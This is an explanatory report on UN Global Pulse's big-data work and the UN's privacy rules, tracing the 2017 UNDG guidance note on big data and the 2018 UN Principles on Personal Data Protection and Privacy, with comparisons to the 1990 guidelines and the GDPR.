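# UN Global Pulse and the 2018 UN Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy

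## What Global Pulse is and why the UN writes its own privacy rules

UN Global Pulse is an innovation team in the Executive Office of the UN Secretary-General. Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, launched it in late 2009 to find out whether the UN could use phone records, social media posts and other by-products of digital activity to detect a crisis while there was still time to respond. The team also began writing privacy policy for other parts of the UN. It drafted a guidance note on big data (very large data sets, many of which accumulate as a side effect of digital services) that the UN Development Group issued in 2017. It then co-chaired the inter-agency group that drafted the Personal Data Protection and Privacy Principles, ten rules that a committee of senior managers approved for the whole UN system on 11 October 2018.

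### A team that worked with other people's data

Ban wanted Global Pulse to help the UN respond to crises faster. The UN often learned how a crisis was affecting people too late to adjust its programmes, even though mobile phones were already producing the information. UN News reported in *Ban urges greater use of data and new technologies to tackle* (2011) that Ban said companies were studying such data to understand their customers, and argued that the UN had to do the same for people who were losing jobs, getting sick or struggling to feed their families.

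Five years after the launch, the team had labs in New York, Jakarta and Kampala. It started or finished 25 projects in 2014 and analysed more than 350 million tweets, according to UN Global Pulse's *2014 Annual Report* (2015). One study, with the World Food Programme (WFP) and two Belgian partners, compared mobile airtime purchases in an East African country with a simultaneous household survey. Airtime purchases correlated closely with how much meat, cereal and vitamin-rich vegetables people ate, so the purchases could serve as a faster proxy for food spending. In Senegal, anonymised signals from phone towers showed when people moved to find work or graze livestock. In Indonesia, beef prices quoted in some 14,000 tweets tracked official prices.

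Other projects dealt with more sensitive subjects. The team searched social media in Brazil for signs of stigma against people with HIV, and looked at public Facebook posts in Uganda about contraception and teenage pregnancy.

None of these people had given their information to the UN. They had bought airtime or posted a remark, and a team in another country later studied the resulting data for a purpose they had probably never heard of. The researchers could not realistically ask millions of subscribers for permission. The companies holding the records had to answer to customers and national regulators, and the rules differed from country to country. Removing names solves only part of the problem. A map of herders' seasonal movements identifies no individual, but it could still help someone who wanted to harm the herders.

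Global Pulse had to deal with privacy well before most of the UN had to think about big data. By 2014 it had its own privacy officer, and one of that year's projects tested how to protect privacy in phone data while keeping the data useful.

The team's remit later widened. It has been the Secretary-General's Innovation Lab since 2022, and its methods now include behavioural science and strategic foresight. It has offices in New York, Finland, Indonesia and Uganda. Its money comes through a multi-partner trust fund, which pools contributions from several donors, as its portfolio manager Talea von Lupin explained in the MPTF Office's *Global Pulse* (2026). UN Global Pulse's *Scaling What Matters* (2026) reports 23 projects in 2025, including AI tools that map storm damage and refugee shelters. The listed partners include Globe Telecom, a Philippine phone company, so the earlier questions about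 phone data remain. In October 2026, UN Global Pulse announced grants to two UN innovation projects.

### The basic terms

When a woman in a refugee camp gives an aid agency her name, phone number and household size to receive food vouchers, she becomes a data subject. The details are personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Processing is everything the agency does with them, including writing them down, storing them, passing a list to the shop that accepts the vouchers, and deleting the list. The agency also needs a legal basis, which is a recognized ground for processing. That might be her consent or the agency's mandate to feed people in the camp. The difference matters to her because a hungry person who gives consent in exchange for food may not be giving it freely.

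The term "identifiable" is hard to apply to big data. A phone company can remove the name and number from call records, but the records may still show which towers the phone used. If they show where the phone is at night and during working hours, a neighbour could work out whose it is. Combining records into district totals lowers that risk but loses some detail.

### Why national law does not settle the matter

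In many countries a national law defines these terms and a national regulator enforces them. An aid agency that is a charity has to comply. A UN agency is in a different position because states have given the UN privileges and immunities, which are legal protections that keep national courts and regulators from exercising power over it. The main source is a 1946 convention, which makes the UN's archives inviolable and gives the UN immunity from legal process unless it waives that immunity. A 1947 convention gives similar protection to specialized agencies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), and headquarters agreements with host countries add further provisions.

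The refugee example shows the reason for this immunity. If a government could send inspectors or a court order to the UN's office in its capital, it could obtain files on people who had fled from it or complained about it. Immunity protects those people. It also means that if the agency loses the woman's file, or shares it with someone it shouldn't, she cannot expect the local privacy regulator to issue an order against the agency.

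Whatever protection she has must therefore come from the organization's own rules. These rules vary across the UN because many of its agencies have their own founding treaties and governing bodies, and each makes its own internal law. Some adopted data protection rules early. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) published a data protection manual in 2010, before it joined the UN system, and the refugee agency UNHCR adopted a policy in 2015 on the personal data of the people it serves. Someone whose data was held by a different agency might have had no comparable rules to rely on.

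Global Pulse belongs to the Secretary-General's office, but it carries out some of its activities through the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and UNOPS, the UN's project services office, under the rules of those two bodies.

### The 1990 guidelines

There was one common text, a set of guidelines on computerized personal data files that the General Assembly, in which all member states sit, adopted on 14 December 1990 in resolution 45/95. The Assembly asked governments to take the guidelines into account in their laws and intergovernmental organizations to respect them in their own work, according to the library summary of the UN General Assembly's *Guidelines for the Regulation of Computerized Personnel Data Files* (1990).

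The text came from Louis Joinet, a special rapporteur (an independent expert with a UN mandate). Part A of *Revised version of the guidelines for the regulation of computerized personal data* (Joinet, 1990) contains ten principles for national law. Much of it would be familiar to a privacy lawyer today. Those who keep files should collect information fairly and lawfully, check its accuracy, specify a purpose and keep the data no longer than that purpose requires. People should be able to see what a file contains about them and have errors corrected. Files should generally not include data likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, such as data on ethnic origin or political opinion.

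Under Principle 8, every country's law should designate a supervisory authority that offers guarantees of impartiality, technical competence and independence from those who process the data. Breaches should carry criminal or other penalties, and individuals should have remedies.

Part B, on international organizations, is much shorter and weaker on this point. The guidelines "should apply" to their files too, with adjustments for the difference between staff records and records about outsiders. Only one sentence covers supervision. Each organization should designate "the authority statutorily competent" to supervise, meaning whoever has that power under the organization's own statute. Part B does not mention independence, impartiality or penalties.

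On the plainer reading of Part B, an organization can name one of its own departments as the supervisory authority. One could argue that principle 8's independence requirement still applies, since Part B applies the guidelines as a whole. That is hard to sustain, because principle 8 is addressed to "the law of every country", and Part B has its own sentence on supervision, which would be superfluous if principle 8 already covered it. The plainer reading also weakens the right of access, because principle 4 provides for a remedy, if need be, with the authority that principle 8 describes.

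A humanitarian clause also lets an organization depart from the principles when a file is used to protect the human rights of the person concerned or to provide humanitarian assistance. This could cover a large share of the files that UN agencies keep on people outside their staff, including the woman's voucher record.

The last lines of Part B, which also bear on immunity, say that national legislation should contain a similar exception for organizations whose headquarters agreement "does not preclude" that legislation from applying. The drafters evidently assumed that some headquarters agreements do exclude national privacy law.

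In May 1994 the Secretary-General's staff wrote to 62 UN bodies to ask about their follow-up to the guidelines. The United Nations' *Question of the follow-up to the guidelines for the regulation* (1994) records that ten had answered by December, and UNHCR was not among them. Most of the substantive answers concerned staff and payroll records. The International Court of Justice did not yet use computerized files. The International Labour Organization (ILO) supported the guidelines but had no designated supervisor and no data rules of its own, and was only then phasing out a second set of personnel files that staff were not allowed to see. WHO's answers seem inconsistent, since its personnel division followed the guidelines but its information systems division did not regard the personnel data in its main administrative system as personal data "per se". This evidence is old and the sample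 is poor, but it shows little sign of a working system of supervision four years after the resolution.

Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, proposed a full rewrite of the 1990 text in July 2024. Brian Nougrères (2024) found in *Right to privacy* that the 1990 text does not mention transparency, confidentiality, demonstrated responsibility (the duty to show that one complies), impact assessments, data protection officers or a right to compensation. The proposed replacement has 24 principles, including new ones on automated decisions, children's data and explanations of decisions that affect a person.

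The draft would make the supervisor in each state far stronger by giving it full autonomy, fixed terms, freedom from instructions, powers to investigate and sanction, and enough money and staff. For international organizations, the draft changes "should" to "shall". It also replaces their explicit permission to depart from the principles in humanitarian work with a call on states to adopt special measures that facilitate such work. But an international organization's supervisor would still only be the authority that is competent "under its statute". The draft, written 34 years after the old text, still does not require autonomous supervision of the UN itself, although the expert who wrote it had just listed the lack of such supervision among the old text's gaps.

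### Global Pulse's own rules

Global Pulse wrote its own privacy rules because it had no national law to adopt and only an old resolution to build on. In 2014 it set up a Data Privacy Advisory Group with experts from companies, universities and civil society to inform its privacy guidelines. Early members included Sandy Pentland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Umar Saif, who chaired the Punjab IT Board in Pakistan, and Rohan Samarajiva, who chaired the think tank LIRNEasia, according to LIRNEasia's *UN Global Pulse Data Privacy Advisory Group* (2014).

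Members served in a personal capacity and did not speak for their employers. The group made recommendations and discussed good practice, but had no supervisory role. Its members disagreed about privacy. After the first face-to-face meeting, in The Hague in October 2015, LIRNEasia's member complained in a post collected in LIRNEasia's *UN Global Pulse Archives* that Europe had raised privacy protection to "quasi-religious status". The member wrote that researchers in developing countries start from problems such as traffic and disease, and deal with privacy because it gets in the way of solving them. The post is blunter than UN documents usually are, but it describes a real disagreement about whether privacy is a goal of development work or a constraint on it.

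*United Nations Global Pulse Initiative*, UN Global Pulse's overview of its privacy work, includes a 2016 draft of the team's principles. The draft acknowledges resolution 45/95 and is not based on any particular national or regional law. Its sixteen commitments suit a team that receives data second-hand. Under them, Global Pulse does not collect data from individuals for its research but uses what partners have lawfully collected or shared. It does not use personal information, read private communications or try to re-identify people "without the knowledge or proper consent" of the person concerned. It assesses risks before any substantially new project, weighs harms against benefits, and considers effects on groups as well as individuals.

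Read literally, that "or" means it would be enough for people to know about the use, whether or not they agreed to it. The draft also gives people no right to see or correct data about them, and it names nobody they could complain to. That may be defensible for a team working with anonymised records, since it often couldn't tell whose record was whose. But as a model for agencies that register people by name, the draft would have left out a good deal.

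UN Global Pulse soon followed its promise to assess risks with a form for doing so, the *Risks, Harms and Benefits Assessment Tool* (2016). The first level is a checklist for deciding whether a project needs closer review; the team updated it in 2019 and added a more detailed second level in 2020. UN Global Pulse describes the tool as mainly an example for "internal self-regulation", which also describes everything the team had built so far. By then the Advisory Group had become the Expert Group on the Governance of Data and AI.

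### Two bodies with a wider reach

Global Pulse is a team in the Secretary-General's office and cannot impose its rules on WHO or UNHCR, so it had to work through bodies in which such organizations take part.

The UN Development Group (UNDG), since renamed the UN Sustainable Development Group, was the forum for UN bodies that work on development. It could issue shared guidance, which members then put into practice through their own procedures. The 2017 note is typical in that it "encouraged" organizations to set up a mechanism to monitor compliance but did not require one (UNDG, 2017).

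The High-Level Committee on Management (HLCM) brings together senior managers from across the UN system, including humanitarian and technical agencies, to agree on common policy in areas such as staff, finance and technology. Its approval carries more weight than guidance from a development forum because the officials who agree to a policy often run the administrations that must apply it. But the committee cannot amend an agency's statute or overrule its governing body, and each organization still has to write the agreed policy into its own rules.

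## The 2017 guidance note on big data

The guidance note, UNDG's *Data Privacy, Ethics and Protection*, credits Global Pulse in its acknowledgements with developing the text, with contributions from Global Pulse's Advisory Group and other outside experts. Its opening page lists 32 UN bodies, including WHO, UNHCR, IOM and WFP, and states that UNDG's members approved the note by consensus. Mila Romanoff, Global Pulse's privacy officer, told a panel in December 2017 that the note was the first UN-wide instrument on privacy, ethics and data protection in big data (Saez, 2017, *Friends, Foes Of Big Data Discuss Its Promise For Development, Privacy Issues*).

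Sources date the note differently. UNDG's *Big Data for Achievement of the 2030 Agenda*, a plainer layout of the same text without the list of approving bodies, comes from a web folder dated March 2017. UNDG's publication page for the note, *Data Privacy, Ethics and Protection* (2017), gives November 2017, while a UN Global Pulse checklist gives 2018. The 2018 date must be wrong, because Romanoff was already presenting the note as published in 2017. November 2017 is the best date for publication. The text may have been ready by March, though a folder name is weak evidence.

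According to the approval statement, the note's provisions "apply to all UNDG entities". The next pages describe it as "not a legal document" and only a minimum basis for self-regulation. These statements are compatible, though only just, because all the members agreed that the note covers them but each applies it through its own procedures.

### Data that companies collect

The note covers big data that private companies collect in real time as part of their business and share with UNDG members for development work. Phone records, card payments and social media posts qualify. An annex suggests a use for each of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as estimating incomes from what people spend on mobile services. A voucher list in a refugee camp falls outside this definition if an agency collects it directly. A footnote adds that many of the principles may also suit big data that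 agencies gather themselves, for example with drones.

The last of the note's nine principles concerns partners, since the data come from companies. An agency should look into a company's data practices and sign a legally binding agreement with it on matters such as security, storage, re-use and licensing. The company's customers would not be parties to this agreement.

In *Data is the new gold*, a Global Policy Watch paper published in the same month as the note, Adams and Judd (2017) complained that corporate data partnerships had apparently been "subject to no common rules or guidelines". They name Global Pulse once, in a list of participants in a data partnership, and do not discuss the note. Their main concern is ownership and accountability. In one of their examples, the World Bank would own the results of a UN commission's project on civil registration for Syrian refugees. The note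 gives UN bodies a shared list of points to settle with a company, but it has no model contract and leaves ownership of the results to negotiation.

Zwitter (2020), in *International Humanitarian and Development Aid and Big Data Governance*, objects to the idea of "data philanthropy", the corporate data donations that Global Pulse's labs rely on. Companies would have nothing to donate without their customers, and donating may also help them enter new markets. Zwitter raises the possibility of requiring companies to share crisis data through a trusted broker, perhaps a UN one. That would make agencies less dependent on corporate goodwill but would not give customers any more say.

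### Grounds, purposes and consent

The first principle sets out four grounds for using personal data, any one of which is enough: the person's adequate consent, accordance with law, furthering an international organization's mandate, and other legitimate needs to protect the vital or best interests of a person or group. The mandate ground is very wide. A food aid agency, for example, can almost always argue that knowing where hungry people are serves its mandate.

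This also weakens the second principle, which concerns the purpose of data use. An agency should define its purpose narrowly, no later than when it gets access to the data, and its use should be compatible with the purpose for which the company obtained them. A different purpose may still be compatible, and in judging this the agency can consider how the change would affect people, how sensitive the data are and what safeguards are in place. Even an incompatible use can go ahead if one of the four grounds supports it. In practice, the rule makes an agency explain a new use but will rarely prevent it.

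Under the guidance note, consent is adequate only if it is freely given, explicit, informed and in writing. This demanding standard is hard to reconcile with the note's advice on company data, which is to check whether the company obtained consent "directly or indirectly through the online terms of use". Someone who accepts standard terms to get a phone line has hardly given free and explicit consent to a study by a UN agency. The note evidently allows for part of this problem, since it advises weighing harms against benefits even where people have consented.

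A Turkish project shows what consent through company terms can look like. In 2018 Türk Telekom, in collaboration with UNHCR Turkey, UNICEF and IOM, opened a year of anonymised call records to selected researchers. The records covered 992,457 customers, 184,949 of whom the company had tagged as refugees. *Data for Refugees* (Salah, Pentland and colleagues, 2018) reports that customers had consented through "the mandatory user agreement" when they bought the line. A refugee who needed a phone therefore could not have refused the agreement and kept the line. Because this was a company's project in which the UN agencies collaborated, it does not test the guidance note.

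The note also covers cases where asking for consent is unrealistic, such as an emergency in which the agency has lost contact with the people concerned. "As a last resort", data experts may consider using the data in the vital or best interest of a person or group, for instance to save lives or reunite families. They must first make an additional, detailed assessment and find the use fair, lawful, legitimate and proportionate. This is hard to reconcile with the first principle, because if the mandate is a sufficient ground, an agency does not need consent and has no reason to treat using data without it as a last resort. A cautious agency would do the extra assessment anyway, but the text does not clearly require it.

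### De-identification

Under the guidance note, agencies should de-identify personal data where appropriate, and should consider having the company do so before it hands over any data. The methods include aggregation into totals and pseudonymization, which replaces names and numbers with codes. The note's definitions are not quite consistent, because de-identified data are supposed to be untraceable to a person, but pseudonymized data still allow someone to distinguish one individual from another.

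The guidance note warns that someone with enough technology, skill and intent can still link de-identified data to people, so the data may need the same protection as explicit personal data. Staff should not knowingly re-identify anyone without a legitimate basis, and the people who de-identify a data set should not be the ones who analyse it. To judge whether re-identification is reasonably likely, an agency considers the expertise, cost, time and technology it would take.

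*Big data*, an earlier article by the campaign group Privacy International, had pressed Global Pulse on this point. It asked whether Global Pulse, even if it promised not to re-identify anyone, could guarantee that everyone else who handled the data would do the same. The article cited research on 1.5 million phone users, which found that four points of time and place were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Naming the person behind a singled-out record is a further step, which for years took a skilled analyst many hours.

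AI has made that step much cheaper. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) simulated location traces around the real homes and workplaces of 43 consenting volunteers in Switzerland, then had AI agents search the open web for their names. The agents correctly named 18 of the 25 people who could be identified, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes per person. These traces were more precise than phone-tower records, and people in a poor rural district may have much less information about themselves online. Still, an agency applying the note's test of cost, time and expertise should now treat detailed location traces as identifiable far more readily than it might have in 2017.

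Hiding the location does not reliably help either. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025), researchers identified the concealed city in a Japanese release of 100,000 people's movements and matched the data's grid to real coordinates. The protective measures they tried either left too much risk or made the data less useful.

### Groups and context

Data that identify no individual can still endanger a group, as with the map of herders' movements, so the assessment has to consider effects on groups, including those that the law does not recognize and those that nobody had thought of when the agency began using the data. Privacy International gave the example of Côte d'Ivoire, where basic phone traffic data from the operator Orange could be used to infer ethnic, linguistic and political divisions. Zwitter wrote in 2020 that hardly any aid organization dealt with data that identify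 a demographic group rather than a person, but the note had done so, at least on paper, in 2017.

The guidance note's list of sensitive data includes all financial data and data about ethnic origin, health, political opinions, children, and any person or group at risk of harm. The fourth principle adds that context can make other data sensitive too. The location of a bakery is harmless information in most cities, but in a city at war it shows where people gather. A consultancy mapped bakeries, electricity supply and residents' political opinions in Aleppo in 2013 and 2014, then released the results as open data while the fighting continued. Zwitter doubts that the benefits outweighed the risks.

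This creates some tension with the eighth principle, which favours making data open whenever possible unless the risks outweigh the benefits. The guidance note addresses this by treating publication as a separate stage that needs its own assessment, so an agency could use a map internally and still decide against publishing it.

The note also says that organizations should avoid automatic processing "without human intervention and domain expertise" when a resulting decision is likely to have any impact on a person or group. At the panel where Romanoff spoke, Sophie Kwasny of the Council of Europe described a planned right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. The note's threshold is lower and it covers groups, but it gives people no right to invoke. Its stated concern is poor data. In the Turkish records, for instance, 75 per cent of the customers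 tagged as refugees were registered as male. An algorithm that used those records to plan clinics could badly underestimate the number of women, and someone who knew the refugee households would probably notice the error.

### The risks, harms and benefits assessment

The note leaves most of its difficult questions to the assessment. Under the note, an agency should carry out an assessment before any new use of data and before any substantial change to an existing use, including a change of purpose. (The first principle mistakenly refers readers to section 6 for the assessment, which is in section 3.)

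Where possible, a diverse team should do the work, with legal, ethics and security experts as well as people who know the subject. Where "reasonably practical", it should include a representative of the people who could be affected. UN Global Pulse's *Risks, Harms and Benefits Assessment, Level 2* (2020) recommends at least four members. The note does not define who counts as a representative. In the Turkish project, a committee of academics, officials and NGO staff was responsible for representing refugee interests, but a strict reading of the note would call for refugees themselves.

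The team starts with the social, political, religious and geographic setting, then identifies possible physical, emotional or economic harms and violations of rights. It also considers data breaches and how well the people who use the data and the people the data describes understand what the data can reveal.

For each harm, the team estimates likelihood, magnitude and severity. The note does not explain how the last two differ, but magnitude presumably means how many people the harm would reach, and severity how badly it would hurt each of them. On this reading, a leak that brings a million people unwanted advertising has a large magnitude and low severity, while a leak that leads an armed group to one family has a small magnitude and high severity.

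The final step is proportionality, meaning that risks and harms should not be "excessive in relation to" the benefits. This allows some risk of harm, but under the same section, agencies' use of data should not expose people to any harm. Read literally, that sentence would rule out almost any use in a crisis, so agencies presumably have to treat it as an aim and use proportionality to decide actual cases.

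Global Pulse's two-level form gives teams a more detailed procedure, but the instructions on when to complete the second level are inconsistent. According to the second-level form, a team should complete it after finding medium or high risks, while the UN Global Pulse web page mentions only high risks. The form also covers the harm that may result if an agency does not use the data. Privacy International's *Assessing data management activities in the humanitarian sector* reports that the organisation later worked with Global Pulse, the Red Cross and the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data on guidance for such assessments.

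### A hypothetical flood

Suppose a flood drives 60,000 people from their homes in a region where two ethnic groups have been fighting. A UN agency wants to know where to send clean water, and a phone company offers it tower records with each phone number replaced by a random code. This case is invented, but when presenting the note, Romanoff cited the use of anonymised phone data on people's movements in floods.

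The note is clear on several points. The agency should do an assessment before it handles the records. It should treat them as sensitive, because they concern people at risk and the codes still distinguish one phone from another. It should take no more detail than it needs. If daily counts for each area are enough to direct the water trucks, the company should do the counting and keep the individual records. The agency should also sign a contract, encrypt the files, restrict access to staff who need it and delete the data when the work is done. Because the counts miss people without phones, staff who know the area should check the counts before the trucks leave.

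The legal ground is less clear. The company's standard terms do not amount to adequate consent. The agency could rely on its mandate or on the vital interests of people who need water, and it would be wise to do the additional last-resort assessment.

Proportionality is even harder to judge. Suppose the map would bring clean water to 20,000 people two days sooner, but the team estimates a one in a hundred chance that an armed group obtains it and finds a camp of 500 people from the other community. The harm is unlikely and would reach far fewer people than the benefit, but it could kill them. Refusing the data might also lead to deaths. Using larger map areas would make the camp harder for the armed group to find, but also harder for the water trucks to find. The note has no formula for weighing these harms and benefits, and two careful teams could reach opposite decisions.

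The team would also have to find, within a day or two, someone who can speak for the displaced minority, or decide that this is not reasonably practical. If the government asks for the map, the agency should consider the risk of misuse, but the note does not specify how it should respond.

Zwitter's point that no legally binding norms govern aid organizations' use of data internationally matters most if the agency gets this wrong. Under the note, people should have an opportunity to object to the use of their data, and agencies should normally disclose in plain language what they are doing. Like Global Pulse's 2016 draft, the note names no one to hear complaints. If a family in the camp learned of the map, they could complain only to the agency that made it, and only if that agency had set up a way to do so.

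## How the 2018 Principles were drafted and what they say

The guidance note dealt mainly with company data used in development work. The Principles also cover the files UN organizations hold on refugees, patients, staff and suppliers.

### From Valencia to Paris

In September 2016, Global Pulse and the UN Secretariat's Office of Information and Communications Technology (OICT) formed the UN Privacy Policy Group, which drafted the Principles. UN CEB, the board on which the heads of UN organizations sit, lists the group's three objectives on its web page *Personal Data Protection and Privacy*. They were to share information about privacy within the UN, bring existing efforts together, and develop a practical framework for the whole UN system.

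In April 2017 the group held a joint session with Global Pulse's outside advisers, the Privacy Advisory Group. According to UN Global Pulse's annual report for 2018, work on the Principles began in late 2017 and the advisers joined an initial workshop. It is unclear whether that workshop was the April session.

The project was already under way when the High-Level Committee on Management (HLCM) met in Valencia in April 2018 and agreed to work with the group on high-level privacy principles, in consultation with its own technology network and the UN Innovation Network. UN CEB's *Conclusions of the Thirty-Fifth Session of the High Level Committee on Management* (2018) gives three aims: to protect human rights, in particular privacy; to harmonize standards across the UN; and to facilitate "accountable and responsible" processing in support of each organization's mandate. The final text keeps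 all three aims but lists harmonization first and rights last. It also drops "responsible" and changes "protect" to "ensure respect for". These changes make little legal difference, and the new order may not be significant.

The group's members endorsed the draft unanimously, and the committee took it up under "other business" at its next session, in Paris on 11 and 12 October. UN CEB's *Conclusions of the High-level Committee on Management at its thirty-sixth session* (2018) records no debate between the remarks by the chair, Jan Beagle, and the decision. CEB's web page gives 11 October as the date of adoption.

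The committee approved the Principles as "a first step" towards a common framework and noted that they were a minimum standard, which each organization would develop further to suit its own needs and mandate.

The committee described the people it wanted to protect as those "working for, associated with or under the care of" the UN. That description fits a staff member or a refugee, but not obviously a phone subscriber whose records a Global Pulse lab is studying. The Principles themselves, however, apply to data about any identifiable person, so they cover the subscriber if the records could identify her.

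### What Global Pulse did

Global Pulse and OICT co-chaired the UN Privacy Policy Group, and Global Pulse was its only secretariat. The group's *List of member organizations* names 30 members, including the two chairs, that "prepared and endorsed" the Principles. Four observers supported the review: HLCM's secretariat, its technology network, the office that coordinated UN development operations, and the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation.

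Eight of the group's thirty members, including the legal office and the peacekeeping department, were parts of the UN Secretariat rather than independent organizations. The Food and Agriculture Organization had approved the guidance note but was not in the group, although one of its officials attended the Paris meeting. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the Universal Postal Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization were in the group but had not been among the bodies behind the note.

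Accounts of Global Pulse's role differ slightly. Its annual report uses the term "co-led", and the October minutes describe a group "organized by" Global Pulse and OICT. In a 2018 article for the UN Chronicle, a United Nations magazine, Global Pulse's director, Robert Kirkpatrick, and Felicia Vacarelu write that Global Pulse "co-founded and chairs" the group, and don't mention OICT. They say Global Pulse spearheaded the guidance note, but they credit the Principles to the group. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency and a member of the group, also credits the group with the drafting.

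These sources name few individuals. In November 2020, two years after the approval, the United Nations (2020) identified Kirkpatrick as a co-chair of the group. UNICC (2019), the UN's shared computing centre, named three of its own staff as contributors and quoted a message of thanks from Mila Romanoff, the Global Pulse privacy specialist who had presented the guidance note.

The public record does not show who drafted which clause. Global Pulse probably influenced the wording more than an ordinary member did, because a secretariat usually circulates drafts and collects comments. Similarities with its earlier work are weak evidence of this. For example, the Principles mention harm to groups, a long-standing concern of Global Pulse. But the guidance note had adapted its definition of a group from the UN human rights office, which was also a member and could have raised the concern itself.

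### The European motive

The minutes also give a diplomatic reason for approving the text, which is that the UN's Legal Counsel was in talks with the European Union about its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, between the Valencia and Paris meetings.

The regulation matters to the UN whether or not it binds the UN directly, because it binds many of the UN's partners. It restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, including transfers to international organizations. A Dutch charity that wants to share a list of aid recipients with WFP has to consider how the data will be protected once WFP holds them. A European company that stores UN files faces similar questions. If enough partners decided they could not safely send data to the UN, some of its programmes would be at risk.

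Beagle told the committee that the Principles, and the policies organizations would base on them, would "greatly facilitate" the Legal Counsel's talks. According to the minutes, adoption would also "send a strong signal" to the EU, governments, suppliers and partners that the UN was keeping up with developments in data protection, in a way consistent with its privileges and immunities.

The talks seem more likely to have persuaded senior managers to approve the text than to have prompted the group to start writing it. The Valencia decision does not mention the EU, and by then the group had already been drafting for months. But the EU had adopted the regulation in April 2016, five months before the group first met, and privacy specialists at the UN almost certainly knew about it.

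### The ten principles

UN CEB's *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* is about 600 words long, including the introduction, and nearly every provision uses "should". It covers personal data in any form, whether on paper registration cards or in a database, and it also covers contractors who process data on a UN organization's behalf.

The first two principles concern grounds and purpose. An organization should process data fairly, in accordance with its mandate, and on at least one of four grounds:

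- the consent of the data subject;
- the data subject's best interests, consistent with the organization's mandate;
- the organization's mandate and governing instruments;
- any other legal basis that the organization has specifically identified.

When a woman registers for food vouchers in a refugee camp, the agency can rely on its mandate to process her data and does not need her consent. The second principle requires the agency to specify its purpose, which should take account of the relevant rights and interests. It also rules out any use incompatible with that purpose. If the agency collected her details to distribute food, it would need a convincing argument that using them to study political opinion in the camp was compatible with that purpose.

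Three principles govern the data the agency keeps. The data should be relevant and limited to what the purpose requires, so the file should include household size but probably not her religion. The agency should keep the file only as long as the purpose requires. It should also keep the file accurate and, where necessary, up to date, because an outdated household size could leave a new baby without rations.

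Another three principles protect the file from other people. The agency should process it "with due regard to confidentiality" and secure it with organizational, administrative, physical and technical safeguards. It may transfer the file to a third party if it "satisfies itself" that the recipient gives the data appropriate protection. This test could hinder a government that asks for a list of refugees, since an agency that took it seriously would have to refuse if it expected misuse. But the agency applies the test itself, and the principle does not call for a written agreement or a second opinion.

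The remaining two principles, transparency and accountability, concern what the agency should do afterwards for the people whose data it processes. Where appropriate and possible, it should tell them about the processing and how to request access to their data or have the data verified, corrected or deleted, as long as this does not frustrate the purpose of the processing. This falls short of a right, since the text does not set a deadline for an answer or provide for an appeal against a refusal.

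The document addresses accountability in one sentence, under which organizations should have "adequate policies and mechanisms" for following the Principles. This is less demanding than the General Assembly's 1990 guidelines, which called for each organization to designate a supervisory authority.

### Comparison with Article 5 of the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out its basic principles: lawfulness, fairness and transparency; purpose limitation; data minimization; accuracy; storage limitation; integrity and confidentiality; and accountability. The UN text has a counterpart to nearly all of them, and some of the wording is close. Both texts call for data to be relevant, adequate and limited to what is necessary, as well as accurate and, "where necessary", up to date. The drafters very likely consulted the regulation, although older privacy laws contain similar phrases.

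The UN Principles are stricter than Article 5 in one respect, because they have no exception for archiving, research or statistics. Article 5 treats further use for these purposes as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards, and allows data to be stored longer for them. On a strict reading of the Principles, a UN lab that wanted to analyse an agency's old registration files would have to show that the research was compatible with the reason for collecting them.

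The GDPR is stricter in other respects. It requires lawful processing, while the UN text refers to "legitimate" processing under the organization's own mandate. An EU public body that relies on its public task needs a basis in EU or national law, but a UN organization can itself identify another legal basis. Article 5 of the GDPR also requires whoever controls the data to show that they comply. Under the Principles, organizations should have policies and mechanisms, which is easier to meet because an agency can have a good policy that its field offices don't follow.

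Comparing the two lists also makes the UN text look stronger than it is, because Article 5 is only one of the GDPR's 99 articles. Others give people enforceable rights and set up independent regulators with the power to fine. The European Commission must consider such rights and independent supervision when it decides whether an international organization protects data adequately. The Principles provide for neither, which limits how much they could help the Legal Counsel.

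### What changed from the guidance note

| Subject | Guidance note (2017) | Principles (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Mainly big data that companies share for development work | Personal data in any form, across the UN system |
| Consent | Freely given, explicit, informed and in writing, with a chance to withdraw or object | Consent, with no definition |
| Other grounds | Accordance with law; mandate; vital or best interests of a person or group | Best interests of the data subject; mandate; any basis the organization identifies |
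| Incompatible use | Possible if one of the grounds supports it | Ruled out |
| Assessment | A full principle, with factors to weigh and a proportionality test | One sentence in the introduction |
| Harm to groups | Part of every assessment | Optional benchmark for non-personal data, and a general call for caution |
| Sensitive data | Eleven categories with stricter protection | No list |
| Automated decisions and re-identification | Restricted | No rule |
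| Open data | Favoured unless risks outweigh benefits | No rule |
| Outside parties | Due diligence and binding contracts with data suppliers | A check on whether recipients protect the data |
| Access, correction and deletion | No provision | Information on how to request them |
| Immunities | No provision | Expressly reserved |

Neither the Principles nor the October minutes explain these changes, so any account of the reasons must be inferred from the two texts. The committee did not withdraw the guidance note, and UNDG's members could go on using it for company data. But the postal union and the atomic energy agency had not approved any common text containing the rules that appeared only in the note.

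Several changes follow from the wider scope. A preference for open data suits rainfall maps and food prices but not medical files, and dropping it does not weaken protection for the people in those files. Written consent is impractical where many people cannot read. The note's rule on outside parties dealt with data coming in from companies. An agency that registers people itself has more reason to worry about the data it sends out, which the transfer principle covers.

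The fourth ground may be open-ended for a similar reason, because a text that covers payrolls, pensions and supplier contracts has to suit organizations with very different internal laws. The words "specifically identified" set some limit, since they suggest that an organization must name the basis and cannot invent one after a complaint. But the Principles do not restrict what the basis may be or require anyone outside the organization to approve it.

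The note had also told UNDG's members to comply with applicable privacy laws. That was reasonable when the data came from a phone company subject to national law. In a text about the UN's own files, the same instruction might have implied that national law governed them. The Principles omit it and state that implementation is "without prejudice" to privileges and immunities. This is consistent with the UN's wish to show the EU that it took data protection seriously without accepting that EU law applied to it.

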